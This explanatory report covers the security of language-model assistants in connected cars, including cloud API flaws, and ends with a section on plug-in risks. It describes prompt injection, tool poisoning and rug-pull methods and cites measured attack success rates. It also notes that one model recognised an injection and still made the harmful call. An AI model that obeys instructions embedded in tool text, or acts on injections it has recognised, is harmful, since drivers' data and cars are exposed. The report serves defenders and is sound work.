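# Security of language-model systems in connected cars: how attackers get in and how the systems are hardened

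## How a language model is connected to a car

A connected car has its own mobile-data link, which it uses to exchange information with the carmaker and internet services. Many of these cars have accepted spoken commands for years, but only from a fixed list. Carmakers are now replacing the list with large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what text should come next, and use the same kind of prediction to produce replies. The driver can talk in ordinary sentences, and the model picks the function or service that seems to fit.

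Older voice systems could read a text message aloud, but nothing in the message could trigger a command. A language model processes the message and the driver's request in the same way, and in some cars it can also open the glove box or change the destination. Much of the difficulty in securing these systems comes from this combination.

An assistant is a language-model system that talks with people in the car and can call vehicle functions and outside services. Carmakers also use related models for driving. These driving models interpret the road scene or propose manoeuvres, and their route to the car's controls is different from the assistant's.

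### The parts

The microphone feeds either a speech recogniser, which turns sound into text, or an audio model, which processes the sound directly. Ordinary software can search a transcript for suspicious content, but it can detect much less in raw sound. The text or sound then goes to the language model, usually in a data centre, though the electric-car maker Rivian combines large cloud models with smaller ones in the car.

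A language model only produces output, so to warm a seat it has to write a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its settings, which other software then carries out. Developers decide beforehand which functions to include in the list of tools the model receives. For navigation apps, Google (2025) offered developers three kinds of request, or "intents", that its Gemini assistant can make: start navigation, show search results, or run a custom action such as reporting a traffic jam. Nobody can get the model to use a function that has no tool unless the software has some separate flaw, so the list of tools is the first thing to examine in any such car. A third-party service can add its own set of tools, called a plug-in, to the list. Many tools use an API, an interface that lets one program request data or an action from another.

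The assistant runs on or connects through the head unit, which is the infotainment computer behind the dashboard screen. The telematics unit, a computer with a cellular modem, links the car to the carmaker's cloud. The control units are small computers that operate the brakes, steering, doors, heating and other functions. A gateway filters traffic between the control units and the head and telematics units, which communicate with the outside world.

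The Cadillac Lyriq, an electric SUV from General Motors (GM), has versions of several of these parts. One GM software notice lists a "Telematics Communication Platform" and fixes for connectivity and infotainment apps. Another covers an update, which GM delivers wirelessly, to the body control module, a unit that usually controls lights and locks. A third lists a separate driver-assistance computer and includes release notes about lane changes and automatic emergency braking.

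The phone app is a second way to reach the car. It sends a request to the carmaker's cloud, which passes it to the telematics unit, and the car unlocks or starts warming up without using a microphone or language model. But the app and the language model are becoming less separate. GM plans to replace its brand apps next year with a single app that includes an AI chat and shows video from the car's cameras after a theft alarm (Dnistran, *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq*, October 2026).

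### From a sentence to the defroster

The example "It's foggy and freezing in here" comes from *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026), which announced Gemini for cars with Google built-in. The head unit in these cars runs Google's software without help from a phone. Google has published the sentence and the resulting actions but not every step between them, so the middle of this sequence follows the general design of such assistants and may differ from Gemini's in detail.

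1. Someone speaks. The microphone picks up the driver, and also passengers, the radio and anyone shouting through an open window, so outside data enters at the very first step. To start a session, Google offers a wake phrase, an on-screen microphone and a steering-wheel button. A press of the button shows that somebody within reach of the wheel wants something. The wake phrase shows only that something made the right sound.

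2. The head unit sends the request out through the telematics unit. In GM's cars this requires a connection to OnStar, the company's connectivity service, and a sign-in to Google's app store, according to GM (2026). Here authority enters for the first time: the request now travels under the account that is signed in, whoever did the talking.

3. Software in the cloud assembles what the model will read. That includes the developers' standing instructions, the list of tools, the conversation so far and the new sentence, plus anything the service has looked up. Most outside data comes in at this step. A cold cabin may call for nothing beyond a temperature reading. Other requests bring in a page of the owner's manual, a text message or a restaurant listing, and strangers write some of those.

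4. The model writes two tool calls, one for the heat and one for the defroster. The driver named neither, and no programmer had to write a rule that links "foggy" to a defroster. The model has chosen what the car should do.

5. Software outside the model receives the calls and either runs them or refuses. Android Automotive OS, the operating system in these cars, lets an app change the climate settings only if the app holds a permission for that. A carmaker can add other checks, for instance on the temperature range, on whether the car is moving, or on whether the driver has confirmed. Rule-based software that does this job is an enforcement layer.

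6. The head unit turns the call into a message on the car's internal network. The gateway passes it on or blocks it, and the control unit for the heating moves the flaps and runs the fan. This is authority in its most physical form, and the control unit exercises it with very little information. It can check that the message has the right form and perhaps that it came from the right computer. It receives nothing about who spoke or what else the model had been reading.

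7. The result travels back and the model composes a reply. On its product page, Google shows Gemini telling the driver that it is turning up the heat and switching on the defroster. The confirmation is model output like any other, so it is decent evidence that the defroster is on and not proof.

An attacker who took over this request could do little harm, though a windscreen that mists over at speed carries some risk. But every other tool on the list uses much the same path.

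### What is on the road in late 2026

Google's deployment of Gemini is the best documented. The rollout began on 30 April 2026, in English in the United States, and covers both existing and new cars. Kim (2026), in *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android*, counted more than 100 models from 16 brands with Google built-in. GM put the number of its eligible US vehicles at about four million, from model year 2022 onwards. Owners have to opt in, so an eligible car does not necessarily have Gemini active. GM instructs its technicians in GM TechLink's *Gemini OTA Update for Google built-in* not to accept on a customer's behalf. Youd (2026) reported in July, in *Honda, Acura add Google Gemini AI assistant in US models*, that Honda plans to offer Gemini in all the models it sells in the US.

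BMW built its new assistant on Amazon's Alexa+ and planned to start with the iX3 in Germany and the US in the second half of 2026, according to BMW Group's *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction*. Tesla uses Grok from the AI company xAI, which processes the conversations, and the car needs Wi-Fi or Tesla's premium data plan, according to Tesla's *Grok*. The Independent's *Tesla rolls out Grok AI assistant to UK and Europe* reported that Grok reached Britain and the rest of Europe with software version 2026.2.6. Rivian released its assistant first on its R1 trucks and SUVs, and Levin reported that it can move meetings in a connected Google calendar. Public information about Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen is less specific. TechRadar's *Tesla's Summer Update makes Grok the smart assistant* groups them with BMW as makers whose assistants combine language models with in-house voice systems and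 handle both general questions and requests about the car.

Nearly all of these assistants can change the climate settings and play music, and most can navigate. Google adds seating to Gemini's list. The more interesting differences concern things that open, and things that affect how the car drives:

- Grok gained phone calls, media, climate and the glove box in Tesla's summer 2026 update.
- GM's own OnStar AI Assistant, which GM announced in October for release "in the coming months", will control the dome lights, the electronic glove box and the charge port. It will also read tyre pressure, charging status and projected range.
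- Rivian's assistant controls the front trunk, the cameras, the ride height and the drive modes, as Electrek reported. The last two come closest to the way the car moves.
- Electrek also credits Mercedes-Benz's voice assistant with "full vehicle control", without defining the phrase. It presumably means cabin and comfort functions.

These lists change quickly. In April 2026, Grok still issued no commands to the vehicle, according to Tesla's own page. By the summer it did, and Autocar Philippines' *Tesla Grok AI gets new update, can now control more car funtions* noted that Tesla had revised its documentation to match. A security assessment of the spring version would therefore not have covered Grok's control of the glove box. Even when the language model controls few functions, spoken commands can reach others through the older command system, which, according to Tesla's *Voice Commands*,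 covers door locks, wipers and Sentry Mode, the car's camera-based alarm.

Sources also disagree about how much of a car Gemini can access. Walford (2026), in *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant*, described Gemini in GM cars as limited to one vehicle function at a time, with no native access to the car's mechanical state. GM's own assistant is meant to lock the doors, soften the ride, adjust the seats and set the climate on a single instruction. But Google's fog example involves two actions, and Agnihotri listed the current battery level among the things a driver can ask Gemini about. These accounts can both be roughly right if Gemini gets a small set of readings and controls through the operating system (the route described in Android Authority's *Google expands Gemini AI rollout to cars with Google built-in* (2026)) and GM keeps the rest. Anna Santos, who manages GM's voice products,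 similarly told CNBC that an assistant at the top layer of a car's software is limited in what it can do.

None of these companies lists steering, braking or accelerating among the assistant's functions. This is some evidence that the assistant can't control them, but feature lists seldom document what the wiring prevents. Google warns drivers not to rely on Gemini for safety-related matters on the road, but that warning is about wrong answers and doesn't cover what a tool call could reach.

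The assistants are also gaining access to more personal data. *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in October that Google would bring Gemini's "Personal Intelligence" feature to cars with Google built-in over the following months.

### Driving models take another route

Driver-assistance systems control steering and braking, and carmakers have also begun to borrow from language models for these systems. Rivian says its Large Driving Model is "trained like a large language model". In remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, said that cars on the road pick out interesting events, and that Rivian trains a large model on them offline and puts a smaller version back into the vehicles.

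A driving model takes its input from cameras and other sensors rather than from conversation. Its output reaches the steering, brakes and motor through a driver-assistance computer like the one in the Lyriq. An attacker would have to alter what the sensors detect, the training data, or the software while it is being delivered to the car. To attack an assistant, they may only need to get some words into its input. The two systems may share the telematics unit and the update service, so they are not necessarily independent even if the driving model has a separate path to the controls.

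### Who is asking, and on whose authority

A car needs both authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines what they may do. Voice control makes both difficult. Suppose a hotel valet asks the car to open the glove box while the owner's account is still signed in. The request arrives with the owner's credentials. Proper authentication would detect that the speaker is not the owner, and proper authorisation would then let the valet adjust the heating but not open the glove box.

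Prompt injection gets around both checks. It is text, sound or an image that a model treats as an instruction even though nobody with the right to instruct the model gave it. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022. It is direct when the attacker talks to the model, and indirect when the instruction arrives inside third-party content, such as a message the driver has asked to hear. In the indirect case, the driver is the owner and did make a request, so every identity check passes even though the model is acting for somebody else.

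Security engineers call a program in that position a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 to describe a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that held its usage statistics and also the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some debugging output and named the billing file as the destination, so the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to detect that its permission was not meant for this use.

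An assistant is unusually easy to turn into a confused deputy because its language model processes instructions and data together. Software splits everything from step three into short pieces, called tokens, and joins them in one sequence that contains the developers' instructions, the tool descriptions, the driver's words and the text of the message. The model computes its next output from the whole sequence, so any token can influence the result. Developers put markers around the different parts and train models to give some parts more weight than others, which helps. But the markers are also tokens, and the model learns its tendency to favor the developers' instructions in training, so no mechanism enforces it.

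Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs pasted the contents of web forms into their own database commands, so attackers could type commands into a form and the database would run them. The fix was to send the command and the contents separately, so that the database never runs the contents. Language models have no equivalent yet, and it is hard to see what one would look like, because the contents often should affect what the car does. A driver who says "take me to the address Jane just sent" wants part of Jane's message to end up in a tool call. An attacker who sends a message also wants part of it to end up in a tool call. If the model cannot reliably tell the two apart, the software at step five can still refuse some tool calls. For example, it can keep the glove box shut while the assistant is reading out a message, even if the model has written a tool call to open it.

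## Flaws in carmakers' cloud interfaces and accounts

Carmakers' servers accept unlock commands from owners' phones, and researchers have repeatedly taken control of cars by exploiting ordinary web flaws in those servers. An attacker therefore does not need to mislead a car's assistant to unlock the car. None of the break-ins described below involved a language model, but they matter for assistants because carmakers are connecting assistants to the same kind of server.

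### How "unlock" reaches the car

When an owner taps "unlock" in a phone app, the app sends a request to the carmaker's API. The security researcher Sam Curry published one such request from Subaru's app in *Hacking Subaru* (2025). It contained a session identifier, the car's identification number (VIN), the owner's PIN and which doors to unlock. The session identifier is a string that the server issues after login so that the app does not have to send the password with every request.

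The server looks up the session, finds the right telematics unit and forwards the command, which reaches the door locks through the gateway. Curry told ReversingLabs that rental scooters work much the same way, with a user account, an app and a SIM card in the vehicle.

An assistant that runs in the phone app or the carmaker's cloud can also use this route. The AI chat in GM's planned app is a likely example. An assistant that works through the head unit, as in the defroster example, may not need the route.

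Before the server forwards anything, it has to establish three things:

- **Identity:** whose session is this?
- **Ownership:** does this car belong to that person's account?
- **Permission:** may this person give this command?

The control unit cannot repeat these checks, so if the server gets one wrong, the car will probably carry out the command anyway.

Programmers can easily forget the ownership check because the app seems to work without it. The app only displays the owner's own car, so every request in normal testing is for the right one. An attacker can change the VIN in the request, and VINs are not secret. Many cars display theirs behind the windscreen, and Curry notes that a number plate is enough to look one up. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) describes apps that tied control commands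 only to the VIN. Of the real-world flaws collected in that paper, 321, just under half, were outside the vehicle, and 245 of those were in cloud platforms.

### Subaru's staff portal

Curry had bought his mother a 2023 Subaru Impreza on the condition that he could borrow it to try hacking it. In November 2024 he started with the customer app but couldn't break in, because its authorisation worked well. He and a fellow researcher, Shubham Shah, then looked for websites that Subaru's employees use, since staff tools can often do much more than customer apps. They found the administration portal for Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service.

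Anyone who knew an employee's email address could set a new password for that employee's portal account. The portal then asked for a second proof of identity, but only the web page enforced this check, and the server returned data without it.

The ownership check did not fail, because the portal had none to fail. Its purpose was to let employees look up any customer. With a surname and ZIP code, an email address, a phone number or a number plate, an attacker could have found almost any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada or Japan, and then:

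- locked, unlocked, started or stopped it
- read its current position and a year of earlier ones, accurate to within five metres
- read the owner's home address, emergency contacts, partial billing details and vehicle PIN
- added a new authorised user.

Curry tested this on real cars. The Impreza's history contained about 1,600 positions. With a friend's permission, the researchers also added themselves as users of her car, waited a few minutes and unlocked it while she watched. She received no email, text message or notification.

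They reported the flaw just before midnight on 20 November. Subaru replied the next morning and fixed it by four that afternoon. Curry published the account in January 2025 and wrote that nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously. He was less optimistic about the design, because an employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a driver in California as part of their normal work, so the use of a stolen staff account doesn't necessarily look unusual.

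### The same mistakes in 2026

*Hacking Two Automakers* (Shah and Curry, 2026) describes an attack on the login servers of two carmakers that asked not to be named. Both ran their customer logins on software called ForgeRock. The researchers gained control of the live servers and could create a valid session for any customer those servers managed. If the customer had a connected car, the researchers could use the session to locate it, lock or unlock it, and start or stop the engine.

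Even a flawless ownership check would not have stopped the attack, because the API would have matched the session to the real owner's account, which is allowed to unlock the car. Both companies fixed the flaw within about two hours and replaced the affected credentials. Their systems served several regions, but the researchers tested the whole chain only on US accounts and cars.

On the same day, Shah (2026) published another account, *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*. Shah, who owned a car from the unnamed brand, took apart its Android app to see which servers it contacted, then moved on to an administration tool. The work began in July and the ForgeRock flaw dates from early 2026, so these are probably separate findings.

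iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles* appears to cover the case from Shah's post. The carmaker had left administrator credentials inside its app, and the researchers worked their way in from a single number plate. Anybody can download an app and read what is in it, so a credential stored there is effectively public. The server then receives a genuine administrator's key and has no reason to refuse it. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* likewise blamed hard-coded credentials and a bypassed multi-factor login, which is close to what went wrong at Subaru two years earlier.

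### From one head unit to a whole fleet

Cars also carry credentials, which the head unit and telematics unit need to connect to the carmaker's servers. A car's owner can take those units apart. In *Driving into the Unknown*, Yan, Crane and colleagues (2025) investigated how much access such credentials could give an attacker. They examined six infotainment platforms and one driver-assistance module, all production systems.

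The researchers began by extracting the firmware, the software stored on a device's chips, and searching it for server addresses and credentials. They then used symbolic execution, which traces a program using placeholders instead of real values, to work out what requests the firmware would send. Finally, they sent altered versions of those requests to the real servers and looked for faults. Only four of the companies permitted this last step. They found 23 flaws in total, and the companies fixed all of them within a month.

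The most serious chain involved Mercedes-Benz. Credentials and certificates from a telematics unit gave the researchers access to the private mobile network that connects the cars to the company's servers. One server on that network, another confused deputy, would make requests on an outsider's behalf. Through it the researchers reached the central server and could call the functions that control locks, ignition, headlights and windows.

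Yan and colleagues put the number of cars at risk at about six million, but they tested only six, all with the owners' consent. The six million figure comes from public reports of how many connected Mercedes cars exist worldwide. The server they entered held about two million accounts in their region, and they note that carmakers often run separate servers for different regions. The flaws are also older than the paper. The seven with entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, all concern Mercedes and date from 2019. The chain is therefore good evidence that one car's credentials can endanger a fleet, but it may not reflect the security of Mercedes cars today.

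The results from the other companies were less dramatic but show how varied the mistakes were:

- FAW-VW, a Volkswagen joint venture in China, had weak passwords on a public server that controlled the horn, engine and locks of about 200 cars.
- A server at the Chinese carmaker Denza could send firmware upgrades to as many as 1,591 cars. The researchers found signs that somebody else had already been inside.
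- Tesla let outsiders register with a tesla.com email address, which opened services meant for employees.
- SAIC, another Chinese carmaker, had put a password in the code of a web page, and the same password opened the server behind it.
- Minieye, which makes driver-assistance systems, had left images for training its machine-learning models open to the public.

### Volkswagen's location data

An attacker can do harm without sending a car any commands, for example by reading its location data. Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, misconfigured two applications and left data from about 800,000 electric cars accessible from the internet for months. The data included precise locations for 460,000 of them, according to Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks*. CyberInsider's *vw suffers major breach exposing location of 800000 electric vehicles* reports that some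 positions were accurate to within ten centimetres and that the data covered 35 Hamburg police cars.

A whistleblower tipped off the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, which told Cariad about the exposure on 26 November 2024. Cariad closed the gap that day, and the story broke a month later. CPO Magazine's *Massive Personal and Location Data Leak Impacts Auto Giant Volkswagen’s Electric Vehicles* traced the exposure to an unsecured Amazon cloud environment and a copy of a program's working memory, which a monitoring tool had made available. Such copies can contain whatever the program was using at the time, including keys.

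Volkswagen replied that the exposure had not affected passwords or payment details, according to CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024). Cariad also described the vehicle data as pseudonymised, with codes in place of names. But *Cloudy View of Auto’s Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) reports that the exposed records included owners' email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. Even without those details, a code gives an owner little protection if location records show the car parked outside the same house every night.

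### How common these flaws are

Five researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, led by Srijita Basu, tried to measure where flaws in car software occur. For their paper, published in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026, they took automotive entries from the US National Vulnerability Database for January 2022 to September 2024 and cross-checked them against other sources. They sorted the resulting 413 flaws by affected software, severity and the stage of development where the mistake arose.

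According to *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026), external applications, which include phone apps, web applications and cloud services, made up 36.2% of the flaws. Chips and embedded software came next with 23.5%, followed by telematics with 14.8%. The researchers also applied the method of a study covering 2010 to 2019 to the newer records and compared the results. The share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled, Basu said in the announcement accompanying the University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car*.

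*Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025) gives yearly counts for 1,663 flaws from 2018 to September 2024. External applications accounted for about 6% of the flaws in 2018–2021 and 32% in 2022–2024. Much of that increase comes from a drop in reports about chips, which fell from 334 in 2019 to one in 2024. With the chip flaws left out, the share for external applications still rose from 28% to 41%, and the number of flaws in them rose from 64 to 168. Reports of database injection, an older weakness that resembles prompt injection, rose from four in 2021 to 40 in 2022.

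These numbers count flaws, not hacked cars. Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, reports that about 45% of the 413 flaws had a high severity rating, but Öz reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the period appear in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The numbers probably also undercount flaws, because public databases mostly list those in products that customers install, and a company that fixes its own server often never files an entry.

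### What an assistant adds

Very few of the flaws described so far are caused by language models. A staff portal with a broken password reset, for example, would still be vulnerable if the carmaker removed the assistant from every car. However, an assistant makes some of these flaws more serious. The reasons given below are inferred from how such systems work rather than from findings in a car.

An assistant that reads a calendar or warms the car at seven each morning needs standing access because it has to act when nobody is there to type a password, whereas a phone app can ask its user to log in again. The assistant therefore holds access tokens, which are credentials that a server issues to a program (unrelated to the text tokens that a language model processes). If the carmaker's cloud stores long-lived tokens for every customer in one place, an attacker who breaks into that store gains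 access to a fleet, much as the researchers did at Mercedes.

Extra safeguards such as PINs are also awkward to use by voice. Subaru's app sent the owner's PIN with each unlock request. A voice assistant could ask the driver to say the PIN in front of passengers, store a copy, or work without one. Storing a copy is the convenient choice, but an intruder could then steal the PIN from the server too.

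The model's provider is a new party with its own API. A carmaker needs a key to use it, and anyone who obtains the key can at least run up charges. They may also be able to read customers' conversations, depending on what the provider stores and what the key permits.

An outside company such as xAI may also process conversations with the car's assistant. Location data of the kind Volkswagen exposed can show that a car stopped at a clinic, and a conversation log might also contain the reason. Basu, quoted by gHale, says people can trick assistants into revealing information, so it matters "what car makers allow them to access".

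In a conventional phone app, the app's code fills in the VIN. If a developer instead lets a language model write the VIN into its tool call, any text that influences the model can influence which car receives the command. If the server properly checks ownership, the worst result is an error message, but otherwise a prompt injection could unlock a stranger's car.

### Defences

Engineers know how to prevent most of these failures, and no single measure covers them all.

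**The server should check ownership on every request.** It should take the customer's identity from the session and look up that customer's cars in its own records, regardless of the VIN in the request. In an assistant, the model should output only the command, such as "unlock", and ordinary software should add the car. If the customer has two cars, the model can choose from a list that the server has already checked. The records must also stay current. Nordqvist points out that fleet operators need to consider what happens to access when a driver leaves or a vehicle changes hands. After a private sale, the previous owner's assistant should lose access immediately.

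**Tokens should be short-lived and narrow in scope.** For example, a token might only allow changes to one car's climate settings for ten minutes, which limits what a thief could do with it. The assistant can obtain new tokens as needed, using a longer-lived credential kept in a better protected service. No credential should be in the text that the model reads, because the model could repeat it in a reply. Instead, the model writes the tool call, and software outside the model attaches the token.

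Short session lifetimes would not have stopped Shah and Curry at the two carmakers with compromised login servers, because they could have created a new session whenever one expired.

**The assistant should have its own credentials.** If it uses the owner's session, the server cannot distinguish a tap on the phone from a tool call from the model. With separate credentials, the carmaker can let the app unlock the doors and refuse the same command from the assistant, or ask the owner to confirm it on the phone. After a break-in, the company can also cut off the assistant without locking every customer out of the app. Third-party plug-ins need their own, narrower permissions for the same reason.

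**Each car should also have its own credentials.** Yan and colleagues recommend that every telematics unit prove its identity with a certificate specific to that vehicle, and that a tamper-resistant chip store the private key. Someone who takes one car apart should then gain access to that car at most. They also advise carmakers to treat requests from the private mobile network with as much suspicion as requests from the internet.

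**Servers can limit request rates and look for unusual behaviour.** Most owners unlock one or two cars a few times a day, so a server can slow down or block an account that tries to unlock hundreds. Staff accounts are harder to monitor this way, since looking up strangers is part of the job, but few employees have a reason to add themselves as a user of a customer's car and then unlock it. Yan and colleagues suggest checking whether the location makes sense before a server allows a critical command, and using machine learning to flag odd patterns, though they did not test either measure. A simpler measure would be to notify the owner whenever somebody gains access to the car, which Subaru's system did not do for Curry's friend.

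A stronger design relies less on the cloud. The owner's phone signs each unlock command with a cryptographic key that never leaves the phone, and the car verifies the signature before it opens. An attacker who controls the login server can still read the car's location but cannot open the doors with a forged session, provided that the server cannot enrol a new phone by itself. This design is less convenient, because support staff could not open the car for an owner who has lost both the phone and the car key, and a cloud assistant could unlock the car only if the owner approved the command on the phone.

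## Plug-ins, tools and outside agents

A company that offers a plug-in supplies the descriptions that the assistant's model uses to choose a tool and the results that the model uses to write its reply. Either text can contain false information or a prompt injection. Better credentials do little to prevent this, because the text comes from a company that the carmaker approved, or from an attacker who has taken over that company's server.

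### How a model picks and calls a tool

Developers often connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP saves them from writing a separate connector for every combination of model and service. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

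Suppose a charging network offers a tool that finds free chargers. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the exchange goes like this:

1. The assistant's software asks the charging network's server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the parameters the tool accepts. Here those might be a location and a plug type.
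2. The software puts the list into the model's context, the text that the model processes, next to the tools from every other plug-in.
3. The driver asks for a charger near the next exit. As in the defroster example, the model chooses the tool itself, so the wording of the description affects whether the model picks it. The model then writes the tool call and fills in the parameters.
4. The software sends the call to the charging network's server, which runs the search.
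5. The server returns a result, which can be free text, structured data, an image or sound. The software adds it to the context, and the model either answers the driver or writes another tool call.

The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the software show the call's inputs before sending them. This works for somebody at a desk, but a driver on a motorway can't safely read the parameters of a charging request.

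Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects an assistant to other agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks on their own. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June (Google, *A year of open collaboration*, 2026). Version 1.0 dates from March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol. An assistant first reads the other agent's card, a file that gives the agent's name, skills and address. It then sends a task, and the agent returns messages and "artifacts", such as a finished booking. The protocol is designed to hide the agent's reasoning and tools from the assistant, so the assistant cannot verify what the agent does with a task, as *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out.

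It is harder to establish how much cars already use either protocol. Upstream's *The New Risks of Automotive AI*, a notice for a webinar with a speaker from Ford, lists MCP among what car security teams must prepare for. This is evidence of interest more than of deployment. None of the experiments in this section took place in a car.

### Altered results

A plug-in can do harm just by returning false data, without giving the model any instructions. Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's Gemini answer questions using a weather service, a Wikipedia lookup and a news service, and altered the services' responses before they reached the models.

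Replacing the location or temperature with a false value succeeded about 90% of the time on both GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini. Replacing dates in the Wikipedia text succeeded 74% of the time with GPT-3.5-turbo and 64% with Gemini. Adding names to news stories while leaving the real ones in place succeeded only 12% and 8% of the time, respectively.

The models sometimes ignored altered text that contradicted their training data. After the researchers changed a passage to put midlife crises between the ages of 1 and 60, the answer still gave 40 to 60. But training data doesn't show whether a particular charger is free tonight. Both models are now old, and newer ones may detect more contradictions, but they will probably still repeat a plausible false price or opening time, because developers want models to repeat what a tool returns.

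### Instructions in tool descriptions

A malicious tool description can contain instructions for using a different tool. For example, the description of a weather tool might contain a rule about where to send the driver's messages. The attack can work even if the driver never asks for the weather, because the description is already in the context when the model writes a call to the messaging tool. Researchers usually call this attack tool poisoning.

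Two studies have measured tool poisoning on a large scale. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected genuine tools from public MCP servers and added malicious ones. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) built their own test system and ran the attacks through twelve frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to connect models to tools.

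| | Wang and colleagues | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 20 model settings | 18 models |
| Legitimate tools | 353, from 45 servers | 5, from one server |
| Attacks | 1,348 test cases | 45 scenarios |
| What counted as success | The model wrote the harmful tool call | The harmful call went out, or the attacker's server received a request |
| Overall success rate | 36.5% | 22.9% |
| Lowest | 5.1% (Qwen3-14b without reasoning) | 0.4% (Claude Fable 5) |
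| Highest | 72.8% (o1-mini) | 49.7% (Amazon Nova Pro) |

In the 2025 study, the most effective attacks kept the user's chosen action but changed one parameter, such as the recipient of an email. These attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. The equivalent in a car would be changing the destination in a navigation request. Every model explicitly refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. Reasoning before answering also raised the success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%.

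Newer models don't all follow that pattern. In July 2026 tests, Shaikh and Montaruli measured rates below 2% for the three newest Claude models, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for two older ones. But Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor, at 43.7% compared with 21.6%. The framework mattered less than the model. Nine of the twelve frameworks had overall rates between 23% and 26%, and none of the twelve deliberately checked the descriptions.

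These success rates include attacks that stole no data. The attacker's server received a request in 742 of the 2,113 successful attacks, and 255 of those requests contained the secret the researchers had planted. Most of the other successful attacks called dummy tools that never contacted the network.

The low rates for the best models may also somewhat understate the risk. The attacks used published techniques, which the models may have seen in training, and a determined attacker would adapt them. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

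A carmaker can't simply look up the rate for its own assistant. The 2026 study included no Gemini or Grok models, and the 2025 study's 59.7% rate is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is several generations old.

### More permission than the job needs

A restaurant plug-in needs a time, a rough location and the number of guests. If its token also gives access to the driver's contacts, an attacker who misleads the model or breaks into the plug-in can get those too.

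Excess permission is harder to spot when it comes from a combination of plug-ins. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) surveyed 1,360 MCP servers for tools that bring in outside content, read private data or send data over the network. It found at least one such tool on 370 servers (27.2%), but only two servers had all three kinds. A reviewer checking servers one at a time would therefore rarely find a complete route for stealing data. But an assistant that can read restaurant reviews, open the calendar and send messages has such a route, even if three different companies supply the plug-ins.

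MCP lets a tool label its own behaviour, for instance as only reading data. The protocol's maintainers call these labels hints and require software to distrust them by default, according to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026). A carmaker should therefore set a plug-in's permissions itself rather than derive them from the labels.

### Changes after approval

A tool can pass a review and become harmful later. *ETDI* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical wallpaper tool that a user approves. The provider then changes it to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload what it finds. The name and version number stay the same, so the software doesn't ask for approval again. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

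*MCPGuard* (2025) describes a case that the security company Invariant Labs disclosed, involving a fact-of-the-day tool. A modified version of the tool sent the user's WhatsApp chat history to an attacker's phone number while still providing facts.

A tool can be changed even if its provider is honest. *MCP-38* (2026) lists several ways a tool can change, including a swapped description, a redirect to another server, new code behind the old description and a compromised software component. It also notes that current MCP software doesn't alert users when a tool's definition changes. The protocol lets a server announce a new list of tools, but an attacker who controls the server also controls the announcement.

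### What Agent2Agent leaves unchecked

*Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of the A2A protocol in cars and identifies three weaknesses. The researchers, from BMW Group and the Technical University of Munich, based their conclusions on the protocol's design and did not test them on production systems.

**A2A authenticates the sender of a message but not its content.** It can verify that a message came from a particular charging company's agent, but if an attacker has compromised that agent, the message still passes authentication.

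**Many fields accept almost anything.** A "TextPart" holds any text, a "FilePart" any file or link, and a "DataPart" any set of named values. Artifact names and descriptions, status messages and metadata are similarly open. Stappen and colleagues suggest that this structure may increase the risk, because developers may skip checks they would apply to an obvious free-text field.

**Nothing marks whether an instruction came from a person or an agent.** Requests have a role label, but in the developer samples in *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) it is "user", even though the sender of an A2A request is normally a program. The assistant should usually obey a driver who says "cancel the booking", but treat the same words from a restaurant's agent as a proposal at most. The model has to guess which of them sent the instruction.

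Lotfi and colleagues converted the specification into a formal model and looked for attacks that remain possible when everybody follows the rules and switches on every optional protection. They found eleven. In one, an agent advertises skills it doesn't have, receives confidential data and returns made-up results. Another can occur when an assistant asks one agent for help and that agent asks a second. If the second agent needs the driver's permission for something, its request reaches the driver with no record of who made it and appears to come from the first agent. If the first agent is malicious, it can keep the credentials for itself.

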